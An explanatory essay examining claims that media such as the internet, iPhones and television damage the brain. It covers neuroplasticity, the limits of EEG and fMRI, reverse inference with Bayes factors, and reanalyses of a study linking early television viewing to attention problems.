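# Claims that new media rewire the brain, and what their record means for claims about AI chatbots

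## What it means to say that a medium rewires the brain

Critics have claimed that television, web search and smartphones "rewire" the brain, and most recently they have claimed it about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Usually, a medium spreads quickly, and researchers measure the brains of people who use it and compare them with the brains of people who do not, or with those of the same people doing the same work another way. The measurements differ, and somebody (a journalist, the writer of a popular book, sometimes the researchers) calls the difference damage. A neural harm claim is an argument of this kind, which uses a measurement of the brain to support the claim that using a medium damages thinking.

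Almost everything people do changes the brain a little, so a difference between two brain measurements is easy to find. Even so, some claims that a medium harms the brain may well be true.

### Learning changes the brain too

Neuroplasticity is the brain's capacity to change with experience. Much of it consists of synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, growing stronger or weaker with use. All learning depends on it. Learning Portuguese, or just a new colleague's name, physically changes the brain, and so does watching a lot of television. Good, bad and pointless habits all change the brain, so such a change is not by itself evidence of harm.

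Take juggling. Driemeyer, Boyke and colleagues (2008), in *Changes in Gray Matter Induced by Learning—Revisited*, gave three balls to 20 adults who could not juggle and scanned them before, during and after some weeks of practice. Grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, increased in an area that handles visual motion, with a hint of the change after only seven days. Then the volunteers stopped practising and the increase receded, although most of them could still juggle fluently. Anyone who had scanned them only in those later months would have seen brain tissue shrinking in healthy people who had put away some juggling balls. (The study had no comparison group of non-jugglers, and neither skill nor hours of practice predicted the growth, so even the cheerful half of the story needs some caution.)

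Reading is a better test because it is a medium. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned children aged about five to lessons in either letters or spoken language, for 30 hours over two weeks. Afterwards the two groups differed in how a patch of visual cortex responded to words compared with pictures of cars, so the lessons had changed the children's brains. But most of the difference came from a decline in the response to words among the children taught spoken language, and the children taught letters did not yet have a response specific to words.

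A determined critic could argue from brain scans that learning to read does harm, though nobody concludes that schools should stop teaching it. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* (2018) describes earlier scans by Dehaene and colleagues, in which the same patch responded less to faces in people who could read than in people who could not. Dehaene's team speculated that face perception might suffer, but Yeatman and colleagues cite evidence that literate people recognise faces and objects better. A behavioural test did find a small disadvantage. Readers have to tell mirror images such as b and d apart, and *A cultural side effect* (Kolinsky and Fernandes, 2014) found that this skill interferes with judging that a familiar object and its mirror image are the same thing.

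### The argument over the internet in 2010

The best-known dispute about plasticity and media began with the technology writer Nicholas Carr. His essay *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008) described an uncomfortable sense that something had been "remapping the neural circuitry" of his brain, and said he had found it harder to concentrate on a book. Two years later he expanded the essay into a book, *The Shallows*, and used neuroscience to explain the feeling.

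Jim Holt's review in the London Review of Books, *Smarter Happier More Productive* (2011), lists the evidence in Carr's book. Researchers had cut nerves in monkeys' hands and watched the brain's map of the hand rearrange itself. In people who had lost a limb, brain areas that once served it seemed to respond to other parts of the body. Violinists had larger brain areas for the fingering hand. The book also cited one brain-scan study of people searching the web. Carr argued from this evidence that bad mental habits can embed themselves in the brain as easily as good ones. In an interview published by LeGro (2010) in *Conversation*, he explained that the connections people use get stronger and the ones they neglect weaken. He presented this mechanism as something one could "theorize", which was a fair description of its standing at the time.

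In his newspaper column *Mind Over Mass Media*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) agreed that every new fact or skill changes the brain's wiring but denied that experience remakes the brain's basic capacities for handling information. He argued that training has narrow effects. People who practise finding hidden words get better at that and almost nothing else, so reading many short messages should not make a person think only in short messages.

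In July 2010, the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons published *Digital alarmists are wrong* in the Los Angeles Times. They pointed out that talk of rewiring turned a claim that people had become less willing to focus into a claim that they had become less able to. They wrote that no experiment had shown new technology changing the brain's organisation in a way that affected focus. They suggested that people might find it harder to concentrate than they had 10 or 15 years before because they had aged. They did worry, however, that instant access to information leads people to overrate their own knowledge.

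Carr had by then answered Pinker in *Steven Pinker and the Internet*, a post on his blog, Rough Type. On a side issue, he effectively countered Pinker's point that IQ scores rose through the decades of television. Carr replied that scores had been rising since the early 1900s, mostly on visual and abstract problems, while vocabulary and general knowledge had stagnated or declined. His main reply, a cleverer one, was that if training is as narrow as Pinker holds, people who skim all day are getting practice at skimming but not at contemplation or deep reading. Pinker himself had written that habits like the last two do not come naturally and need constant upkeep.

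That is a good argument, but it is now about practice rather than the brain. People who stop reading long books may get worse at reading them. A reading test could settle whether they do, and a brain scan would add little. Carr also quoted scientists who shared the worry, including Nora Volkow, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, who said that technology "is rewiring our brains". But an expert's opinion doesn't measure anyone's reading, and Holt could find no study showing that internet use degrades the ability to learn from a book.

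Later work has cast doubt on the dramatic evidence for rewiring. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) re-examines the classic experiments and argues that the brain fine-tunes existing connections rather than giving an area a new function. In the monkeys, most of the change appeared immediately after the injury, which suggests that the "invading" signals had already been there at low strength. The mapping method also misled researchers. They assigned each spot of cortex to the finger that excited it most, so leaving one finger out reassigns its area to neighbouring fingers, even if nothing in the brain has changed. In one experiment, researchers numbed a person's finger and saw this apparent takeover. They saw the same takeover when they left that finger out of their analysis of scans taken before the numbing. As for musicians, people with finer touch may be more likely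 to stick with the violin, and newer work finds normal finger maps in professionals.

*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of three adults before and after surgeons removed an arm, in one case for five years afterwards. When the patients tried to move their missing fingers, the activity closely resembled the pattern from before the operation, and the area for the lips had not spread into the area for the hand. The study had only three patients, Makin co-wrote both papers, and earlier work did report remapping in children. Still, if losing an arm leaves an adult's body map in place, the idea that a search engine remodels the brain wholesale looks far-fetched. These findings are compatible with Carr's milder mechanism, in which use strengthens connections and disuse weakens them, but that mechanism is ordinary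 learning and forgetting.

### Four steps from a brain difference to a harm

To establish that a medium harms the brain, researchers have to show that a measured difference in the brain is real, that the medium caused it, that it lasts after people stop using the medium, and that it worsens an ability people need. The claim fails if any one of these is missing, even if the other three are established.

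Suppose someone scans shopkeepers while they do sums, finds less activity in one brain region among those who own pocket calculators, and claims that calculators damage the mind.

The difference in the scans might be a fluke that disappears when a second team scans more shopkeepers. Calculators could still be doing lasting harm to people's arithmetic, but the scan would not be evidence of it. Or the difference might be real and lasting, and go with bad arithmetic, but only because people who were already bad at arithmetic bought the calculators. Or the calculator might cause both the difference and the bad arithmetic, but both might disappear as soon as the shopkeeper has to add up on paper again. Finally, the change might be real, caused by the calculator and permanent, but matter little because the shopkeeper has only forgotten how to extract a square root by hand, which few shopkeepers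 need to do.

### What the instruments record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as the voltage between each electrode on the scalp and a reference point such as an earlobe. According to *Predicting spiking activity from scalp EEG* (2025), the signal comes mainly from large cells that lie side by side in the cortex, whose tiny currents add up when many of them receive input together. EEG times this activity to the millisecond but locates it only to within centimetres, and movement contaminates the recording. A weaker rhythm at one electrode could mean that a person is bored, finds the task easy or has changed strategy, and the voltage alone is not enough to tell which.

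Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. When brain cells work harder they use more oxygen, but the extra blood that arrives usually brings more than they use, so the signal rises. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured oxygen use alongside the standard signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their own lives. In about 40 per cent of the voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) with a significant change in signal, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. Where the signal fell during arithmetic, the study found no reliable fall in oxygen use, so a brain area that a headline describes as "switching off" may be no less active. Even a true rise in activity does not reveal what a person was thinking or feeling. Concluding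 that it does is an error called reverse inference.

Structural MRI measures the size and shape of brain tissue, not its activity. Software classifies each voxel as grey matter, white matter or fluid. A scan can show more grey matter without there being more neurons. Driemeyer and colleagues list cell size, the density of connections and blood flow among the possible causes. More grey matter is also not always better. *The Effect of Juggling as Dual-Task Activity on Human Neuroplasticity* (2022) summarises a study in which Sampaio-Baptista and colleagues had people learn to juggle for either 30 or 15 minutes a day. Grey matter increased in the 30-minute group and decreased in the 15-minute group, and in both groups the change correlated with how well people juggled.

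Connectivity is a statistical relation between signals from two places in the brain, though the word suggests wiring. One common measure is how constant the timing gap between two rhythms stays. Each stretch of recording gives an arrow of length one whose angle is the timing gap, and the score is the length of the average arrow. The score is one if the gap is always the same, and zero if the arrows cancel, as they do when the gaps are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* (Bastos and Schoffelen, 2016) shows how a high score can arise without any communication between the two places. Two electrodes may pick up the same source through the skull or share a noisy reference, or a third brain area may drive both places. Having less data also inflates the score. Two unrelated rhythms score about 0.45 on average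 over four stretches of recording and about 0.09 over a hundred, so a group with fewer usable stretches can look better "connected" even if its brains are no different.

### How studies are built

A cross-sectional study compares different people at one time, such as heavy and light phone users. It cannot show whether the phone changed their brains or whether people with such brains were more drawn to the phone. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, which helps show which changes came first, but other things also change during that time, including normal development in children. In a randomised study, researchers assign people at random to use the medium or not. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference too large to be due to chance was caused by the medium. This is the strongest design, but it is also the hardest to apply to habits that take years, because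 no one can assign children to watch television for a decade.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Small studies have little power, so they miss real effects, and the effects they do report are often exaggerated or flukes. Replication means repeating a study on new people to see whether the result returns. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, measures and analysis before seeing the data. Preregistration matters a great deal for brain scans because a scan contains many thousands of voxels, and a researcher who is free to look anywhere will find an apparent effect in some of them. The juggling study was itself a replication, and it again found the growth in the visual motion area that had been reported in 2004. It also found new growth in the frontal and temporal lobes, but Driemeyer and colleagues warned readers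 about that result because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of places they had tested.

### Less effort, or less capacity for effort

A person who adds up a bill with a calculator makes less mental effort than a person who does it on paper, and a sensitive enough instrument would presumably detect the difference. Calculators are meant to save effort, so to support a claim of neural harm, researchers would also have to show that the person has become less capable of that effort. No measurement taken while the person is using the calculator can establish this.

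The obvious check is to measure how well the person does the task without the tool. The shopkeeper could be asked to do sums on paper, with some reason to care about the answers. If the shopkeeper does them as well as before, the calculator had only saved work. If the shopkeeper does badly at first but recovers within a week, the skill was rusty, which is a real drawback, but most people wouldn't call it brain damage. Only a loss that persists despite serious practice would justify the stronger term.

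Carr's argument about practice is strongest for children. A child who has always had a calculator may never have learned long division, and so has no earlier skill to lose or recover. Testing that child before and after a month without the calculator would miss the problem. Researchers have to compare children who learned with a calculator to similar children who learned without one, ideally with a lottery deciding who gets which.

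## The claim that brain scans show love for the iPhone

In autumn 2011 the New York Times published *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, an opinion article by Martin Lindstrom (2011), a branding consultant who had used fMRI to find out whether iPhones are addictive. He described the experiment in a few sentences. Working with a San Diego company, MindSign Neuromarketing, he recorded the brain activity of 16 people aged 18 to 25 as they heard a ringing and vibrating iPhone and, separately, watched a video of one. He singled out a "flurry of activation" in the insula, a region of cortex inside the deep fold at the side of the brain, which he linked to love and compassion. He concluded that his subjects were not addicted to their iPhones but loved them, and that their brains responded to the ringing as they would to a partner or relative close by.

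This is mild compared with other claims of neural harm. Lindstrom warned that people devoted to their phones risk cutting themselves off from each other, and he recommended switching the phone off and ordering champagne. But he inferred a feeling from activity in a brain area, a mistake that also appears in more serious claims.

Within days, Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, and 44 colleagues sent the newspaper a letter of objection. The newspaper published a shortened version, and Poldrack posted the full text as *NYT Letter to the Editor* (Poldrack, 2011). The signatories wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones. They added that a brain region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, so the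 activity could reflect any of several processes. They also objected that the results had not gone through scientific review.

Some of them had written to the same newspaper four years earlier, about an article on brain scans of voters looking at presidential candidates. Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* reproduce passages from that article, which reported activity in the insula in people who disliked the candidate John Edwards and interpreted it as disgust. The iPhone article interpreted activity in the same region as love. Poldrack called the voter article "closer to astrology than it was to real science", according to *Growing Pain for fMRI*, a report on the dispute.

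Tal Yarkoni offered a more ordinary explanation for the iPhone result in a blog post titled *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*. A sudden sound or picture makes people pay attention, he wrote, and the insula is active when they do. He doubted that anyone could present any picture or sound to people in a scanner without activating the insula. A comparison with a doorbell would have been an easy way to check, but Lindstrom's article doesn't mention one. Yarkoni also objected to using brain scans to find out whether iPhones are addictive. Doctors diagnose addiction from what people do, such as drinking until they lose their jobs, so the way to find out is to observe and interview iPhone users.

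### An argument in three lines

Poldrack had described this kind of reasoning five years before the iPhone article. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, set it out as an argument in three lines. Applied to the iPhone, it runs:

1. In this experiment, the insula was active when people heard or saw an iPhone.
2. In other studies, the insula was active when people felt love.
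3. Therefore the people in this experiment felt love.

This is reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from brain activity. In most brain imaging experiments, researchers instead put people into a known mental state, or at least give them a task meant to produce it, and look at what the brain does.

The argument is deductively invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. For example, measles causes a fever, but a child with a fever may have flu instead. The iPhone argument would be valid if the insula were active only when people felt love, but nobody who has looked at many brain scans believes that.

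Neuroscientists made the same mistake in their own journals. Poldrack cited a study that scanned rats while they suckled pups or received cocaine. Suckling produced more activity in the striatum, an area linked to reward, so the researchers concluded that rats find suckling more rewarding than cocaine. He described an "epidemic" of such reasoning and admitted that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, explained unexpected activity this way.

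### How far a signal raises the odds

An invalid deduction can still be evidence. A fever does make measles somewhat more likely, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore it. Poldrack used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how much a brain signal should count. For a mental process X and activity in a brain area Z, the theorem is:

P(X given Z) = P(Z given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(Z given X) × P(X) + P(Z given not X) × P(not X)]

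It is easier to use with odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(Z given X) ÷ P(Z given not X)

Poldrack's introductory example was the weather. Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of days, clouds appear on 30 per cent, and it never rains without clouds. Clouds then appear on every rainy day but on only one dry day in eight, so the Bayes factor is 8. Seeing clouds multiplies the odds of rain by 8, from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67.

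Poldrack then tried Broca's area, on the left side of the frontal lobe, which is much better known for its role in language than the insula is for any one function. Researchers who find it active often infer that people were using language. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area. Each entry is a comparison between two conditions of an experiment, such as reading words and looking at a blank screen.

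| | Area active | Area not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 per cent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If a task seems as likely as not to involve language, activity in the area should raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, and one of 10 or more is strong evidence.

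Inferring a mental process from a brain signal depends on the signal's selectivity, meaning how far it occurs with that process and not with others. A signal can be highly reliable without being selective. If an area were active in every language task and in every other task too, its Bayes factor would be 1, and its activity would be no evidence that someone was processing language.

The figure of 2.3 is rough. The database sorted experiments by broad topic, and people may talk to themselves silently during tasks that aren't classed as language tasks, so some of the 199 "other" comparisons probably did involve language. The figure also depends on the size of the area. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres. Many studies that refer to Broca's area mean a region larger than his 20-millimetre cube.

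### The same sum for the insula

Suppose, in Lindstrom's favor, that love always activates the insula. The top of the fraction is then 1. The bottom is how often the insula is active when people are not feeling love. Very few imaging studies are about love, so this is almost the same as the rate across all studies, which is up to a third according to the letter. One divided by a third is 3, so at that rate the Bayes factor could not be much more than 3.

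That would raise even odds to a probability of 0.75. But even odds are far too kind, because before seeing any scan hardly anyone would call it a coin toss whether a stranger loves a telephone. Someone who starts at one chance in 20 should end at about one in seven. (One of Poldrack's slides gives a lower rate for the insula, with some voxels active in as many as 20 per cent of studies. The ceiling is then 5, and one chance in 20 becomes about one in five.)

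The assumption that love always activates the insula was also generous to the claim. Yarkoni quotes Poldrack as saying that the best-known studies of love, by Helen Fisher and colleagues, found activity in the brain's reward areas, not in the insula. If love activates the insula no more often than everything else does, the Bayes factor is 1 and the scans were no evidence of love.

Lindstrom's article does not specify which part of the insula was active, which would have helped in judging his claim. In *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition*, Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues (2012) divided the insula into three parts according to which other brain areas each part's activity correlates with. The upper front part is active in virtually all tasks in which people pursue a goal, so its activity is nearly useless for reverse inference. The lower front part, which earlier work had tied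 to social and emotional processing, is active much less often. Activity there would have been better evidence of some emotion, though not of love in particular.

Lindstrom made the same inference again in a claim that attracted less attention. He reported that both the hearing and the seeing areas of the brain were active whether people heard the phone or watched it, and concluded that they "heard" the silent video and "saw" the sound. He called this synaesthesia, a condition in which one sense triggers experiences in another, but he inferred it from the scans when he could have asked people what they heard.

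### When reverse inference is worth something

Poldrack never argued that researchers should give up reverse inference. His 2006 paper recommended it as a source of hypotheses. In a later blog post, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he regretted that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had become common in peer reviews and said he would never use it in one. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani develop this defence with Charles Sanders Peirce's example of someone who finds fossil fish far inland, reasonably suspects that the sea once covered the land, and then looks for other signs of it. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish this weak use of the inference, which picks out ideas worth testing, from a strong use, which treats the ideas as established. A researcher who saw the insula respond to a ringing phone could fairly have made the weak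 inference and run another experiment.

The psychologist Florian Hutzler went further in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014), proposing to calculate selectivity within a particular task instead of across all of brain imaging. An area that is active in many situations might still be informative among people who are known to be reading. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (2016), Poldrack and Yarkoni accept that such narrower claims may be feasible, and regard the obstacles to reverse inference as practical ones. Poldrack had objected in the 2013 post that researchers almost always use reverse inference where they don't know what to expect, and rarely have earlier data from a similar task. Hutzler seems right in principle, but Poldrack seems right about how researchers use reverse inference in practice. Lindstrom, for example, had no earlier scans of people listening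 to phones they did or did not love.

In a 2014 paper that Calzavarini and Cevolani also discuss, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposes leaving out the prior probability, which is often a guess, and comparing how well rival explanations predict the brain activity. This makes reverse inference more manageable, but it doesn't support the iPhone claim, because the obvious rival explanation, that people noticed a phone ringing, predicts activity in the insula at least as well as love does.

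Researchers can also look for a more selective signal in a network of several areas, which may be more selective than any one of them, although networks can serve many purposes too. They can estimate selectivity from large databases, but they still argue about the results. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe a dispute that began in 2015, when Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth, a database compiled automatically from thousands of papers, to argue that a region called the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, replied that they had mostly compared pain with only three other groups of terms. He also said that they had ranked the terms by the strength of the evidence for a link, when they needed to know how probable pain was given the activity.

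Matching evidence from behaviour also helps, because it makes the inferred mental process more probable before anyone looks at the scan. Poldrack's 2006 example was a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that emotion plays a larger part in some moral dilemmas than in others. People were also slower to approve of acts such as pushing someone to their death to save several others, which the researchers took as a sign of emotional conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, disputes even this example, arguing that the brain areas involved do too many things for the scans to support the theory.

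### What decoders have changed

The most serious attempt to fix reverse inference is the trained decoder. Researchers record brain activity while people are in known states or looking at known pictures, and train a program to tell those states or pictures apart. Then they test the program on recordings not used in training and count its errors. This is much better than inferring compassion from insula activity just because an earlier study linked the two.

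For years, programs that decode mental states from brain scans worked only in a narrow range of settings. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) found little evidence that such decoders worked at new research sites, with new experimental designs or on new groups of people. Decoders for pictures now work more widely. The method in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) decodes what people are looking at across different people and scanners, without retraining for each new person.

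Decoders still perform worse on categories of pictures that were missing from their training data. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, removed every picture of a category, such as animals, from one person's training data, then had three decoders reconstruct pictures of that category from the person's scans. One decoder, MindEye2, included the right object in 44 per cent of cases when the category was in the training data and in 10 per cent when it was not. The best decoder's rate fell from 50 to 31 per cent. Adding artificial scans, generated by a model that predicts brain responses to pictures, reversed part of the decline.

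*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brain regions that respond strongly to pictures of a concept respond specifically to that concept. For 260 visual concepts, the researchers edited the concept out of the pictures and left the rest unchanged, for instance by giving a person an animal's face. They also tried related pictures, such as a beach or a wave in place of a surfer. More than 70 per cent of the regions chosen for their strong response did not respond specifically to the concept. The study relied heavily on a model's predictions of brain activity, so new scans might change the exact figure, but the result seriously weakens the case for inferring a concept from a strong response alone.

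Decoding is still reverse inference, as *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) points out, and it is risky wherever one pattern of activity fits several mental states. It works well for pictures partly because researchers know which picture was on the screen and can check the result against it. For love, the closest thing to such a check is to ask people whether they feel it, which Lindstrom could have done without a scanner. Even a perfect decoder would only identify a feeling at the moment of the scan, and could not show that the phone had changed anyone for the worse.

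### Brain waves have the same problem

Poldrack noted in 2006 that reverse inference has the same limits with any kind of observation, including behaviour. Those limits also apply to EEG. Researchers usually sort the EEG signal into bands by how many times a second it rises and falls: delta is up to about 4, theta about 4 to 8, alpha about 8 to 13 and beta about 13 to 30. They then compare the strength of each band between groups or tasks. Reading weaker theta as less mental effort, for example, is a reverse inference because it treats the band as a measure of one mental process.

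There is good evidence that mental effort changes EEG signals. According to *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort*, harder memory tasks usually strengthen theta at the front of the head and weaken alpha towards the back. But theta also accompanies many other mental processes and states. *Neural mechanisms of uncertain decision-making in anxious adolescents* (2026) links it to cognitive control and to noticing conflicts between possible responses, and *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) links it to attention and to storing and retrieving memories. *Narrowband Theta Investigations for Detecting Cognitive Mental Load* (2025) adds arousal, motivation, deep relaxation and sleep. Because theta occurs in both hard thinking and sleep, it can't be evidence of either without a lot of context.

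The same change can look healthy in one setting and unhealthy in another, so "more theta" or "less delta" can't be judged good or bad without knowing what the person was doing. Stronger frontal theta is a normal response to a difficult task, but *The correlation between muscle strength, inhibitory function, and cognitive function* (2025) links it at rest to lower scores on a test of mental ability in older adults. *Electroencephalographic power spectrum patterns related to the intelligence of children* (2025) describes a rise in delta as abnormal in people who are awake and resting, but healthy during a task.

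There is also little reason to expect a frequency band to be more selective than a brain area in an fMRI scan. Broca's area became less informative as Poldrack enlarged the cube, and an EEG electrode picks up signals from a wide stretch of cortex. To calculate a Bayes factor for theta and effort, researchers would need to know how often theta strengthens when people work hard and how often it does so when they don't. The second number tends to be missing when researchers infer mental processes from these bands, as in the 2025 EEG study of essay writing with ChatGPT. They could follow Hutzler and estimate it within the task itself, by recording people as they write easy and difficult passages and asking them how hard they are working.

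## Television: passive brain waves and children's attention

Researchers were inferring mental states from EEG bands half a century before ChatGPT, when the medium that worried people was television. In 1971 Herbert Krugman, who ran public opinion research at General Electric, published *Brain Wave Measures of Media Involvement* in an advertising journal. He had recorded the EEG of one person, a 22-year-old secretary, from an electrode at the back of her head while she looked at a magazine advertisement and watched three television commercials. Her EEG showed more fast activity during the magazine advertisement and more slow activity during the commercials. Krugman concluded that her brain was responding to the medium more than to any particular commercial, and that television is a passive medium compared with print.

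He already believed this. A year earlier, he and Eugene Hartley had published a paper called *Passive Learning from Television*. He did not present it as bad news, since an advertiser may be pleased if people absorb a commercial without effort.

Other people treated the finding as bad news. Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, drew on EEG research in *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978) to argue that television puts viewers in a trance-like state in which images enter the mind without thought. The educational psychologist Jane Healy took up the worry about passive brains in *Endangered Minds* (1990), a book about children. In under 20 years, a recording of one adult looking at advertisements had become part of an argument about how children's minds develop.

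### What alpha waves indicate

The critics' argument depends mostly on the alpha band. Alpha is strongest at the back of the head when people sit awake with their eyes closed, and it weakens when they open their eyes and look at something. This pattern helps explain why people came to treat alpha as the sign of an idle brain.

But alpha doesn't reliably indicate idleness. Although hard tasks often weaken it, alpha at the back of the head can increase when people hold a list of letters in memory or try to think of unusual uses for a brick. A common explanation is that the brain is suppressing visual input that would interfere with the task. Someone with strong alpha could therefore be half asleep or thinking hard. Closing the eyes also strengthens alpha, which suggests that strong alpha isn't harmful in itself.

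Some of the difference Krugman found between the magazine and the commercials may also have come from the secretary's eye movements and muscle activity. A reader's eyes jump several times a second and move more than a viewer's, and eye movements affect alpha. Muscles in the face and neck produce fast electrical activity that an electrode can pick up along with beta.

Later EEG studies do not fit well with the idea that television produces one passive state whatever is on. Rothschild, Thorson and colleagues (1986), in *EEG Activity and the Processing of Television Commercials*, used commercials to change people's EEG and found that the level of activity correlated with several measures of what people learned and felt. If viewers were in a trance, their brains should not respond so differently to different advertising content. Researchers were also unsure how much EEG could tell them. *Using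 Brain-Wave Measures to Assess Advertising Effects* (1983) reviewed the literature to establish what was needed to decide whether EEG is a useful indicator of people's responses to advertising.

Nearly five decades after Krugman's study of one secretary, *Measuring consumer neural activation to differentiate cognitive processing of advertising* described an attempt to repeat his work with modern equipment. The first of its two experiments largely supported his findings on how beta, theta and alpha waves vary as people watch commercials repeatedly. But the experiments compared more effective advertisements with less effective ones, so they provide little evidence on whether television makes people more passive than reading does.

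### The 2004 study of attention

Healy later made a broader argument in a 2004 *Pediatrics* commentary, *Early Television Exposure and Subsequent Attention Problems in Children*. She wrote that because the developing brain is plastic, repeated exposure to any stimulus may set up particular circuitry or deprive the brain of other experiences. This is as true of picture books and pets as it is of television.

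Healy was commenting on *Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children* (2004), by Dimitri Christakis and colleagues, which became the best-known evidence that television damages attention. The researchers used a long-running American survey in which mothers had reported how much television their children watched, with data on 1,278 children at age one and 1,345 at age three. When the children were seven, parents rated their behaviour on a hyperactivity scale. The researchers classed children as having attention problems if they scored at least 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which about 10 per cent did.

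Each extra daily hour of television, at either age, was associated with 1.09 times the odds of attention problems. For a child with a 10 per cent risk, or odds of 1 to 9, one extra hour a day would correspond to a risk of 10.8 per cent, and three extra hours to about 12.6 per cent. An increase of this size would matter across a whole country if television were the cause, but it would be hard to notice in any one child.

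News coverage went further. An Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2004) began by saying that television might permanently "rewire" the developing brain. The researchers had not measured the children's brains. Christakis supported the idea by citing experiments on newborn rats, in which the amount of visual stimulation changed the brain's structure. He suspected that fast-paced images, and probably not the content of the programmes, were to blame, although the researchers had no record of what the children had watched. The data also contained no diagnoses of attention-deficit disorder.

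Differences between families could also explain the result. Families whose toddlers watch five hours a day differ in many ways from families whose toddlers watch none, and some of those differences may affect attention. Christakis and colleagues adjusted for several of them, including the home environment. In 2010 Michael Foster and Stephanie Watkins reanalysed the same survey without assuming that every extra hour adds the same risk, and found an association only at very high levels of viewing. When they added two more background characteristics to the analysis, the remaining association disappeared.

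### Running every defensible analysis

One reanalysis can't show who is right, because Foster and Watkins made choices of their own. A more systematic approach is multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable choices at each stage and run every combination. If there are three reasonable cut-offs for "attention problems", two ages at which to measure viewing and four reasonable sets of background characteristics, there are 24 analyses. A finding that appears in nearly all of them doesn't depend much on the choices, while one that appears in only three probably does.

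*Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems* (McBee, Brand and Dixon, 2021) reports 848 analyses of data on 2,108 children from the survey that Christakis and colleagues had used. Some were ordinary regressions. Others used propensity scores, which estimate from a child's background how likely the child was to watch a lot of television, to compare heavy and light viewers with similar scores. Only 166 analyses, or 19.6 per cent, showed a statistically significant link between more television and worse attention, and most of those relied on questionable choices.

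A 2019 conference version of *Challenging the Link* shows how much one choice can matter. The original study set its cut-off for attention problems at a score of about 120. There was no strong reason to prefer 120 to nearby scores, so the conference version tested every cut-off from 110 to 130. The link between television and attention problems was significant only at 123 and 124. It is hard to see how television could harm attention in a way that appears at 124 but not at 122 or 126.

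In the same analysis, toddlers with a difficult temperament, which includes a short attention span, watched more television. Parents of a restless two-year-old may well switch on the television to get some peace. In that case, the restlessness would come before the viewing, and the child would probably still be restless at seven.

The figure of 19.6 per cent is not the probability that television harms attention. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* Some analyses are better than others, and all of them use the same children, so one quirk in the data can produce dozens of significant results together. For the same reason, a figure above the 5 per cent of false alarms expected from unrelated tests does not prove that television has an effect.

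A nonsignificant result is also only weak evidence of no effect, especially when the suspected effect is this small. The 2019 version's conclusion that early television has "no real effect on later attention" was too strong. The published paper's conclusion that these data do not provide compelling evidence of harm seems right.

### Other children, other surveys

Evidence from other surveys is mixed. A Japanese study, *Early Television Exposure and Children's Behavioral and Social Outcomes at Age 30 Months*, linked hyperactivity and inattention to the hours children watched at 18 months but not to the hours they watched at 30 months.

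The most careful recent study, *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms* (Murray, Casey and colleagues, 2025), used a British survey of children born around the start of the century, with viewing data on more than 13,000 of them. Parents reported how much television and video their children watched at age three, and rated their restlessness and inattention at age five on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers gave more weight to children whose viewing was unusual for their background, which made heavy and light viewers more alike in factors such as poverty, infant temperament and parents' mental health.

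Children who watched more than three hours a day scored 0.35 points higher than those who watched between one and three. The gap was 0.60 before the researchers adjusted for background, so a large part of it came from differences between families. Children who watched up to an hour did no better than those who watched between one and three.

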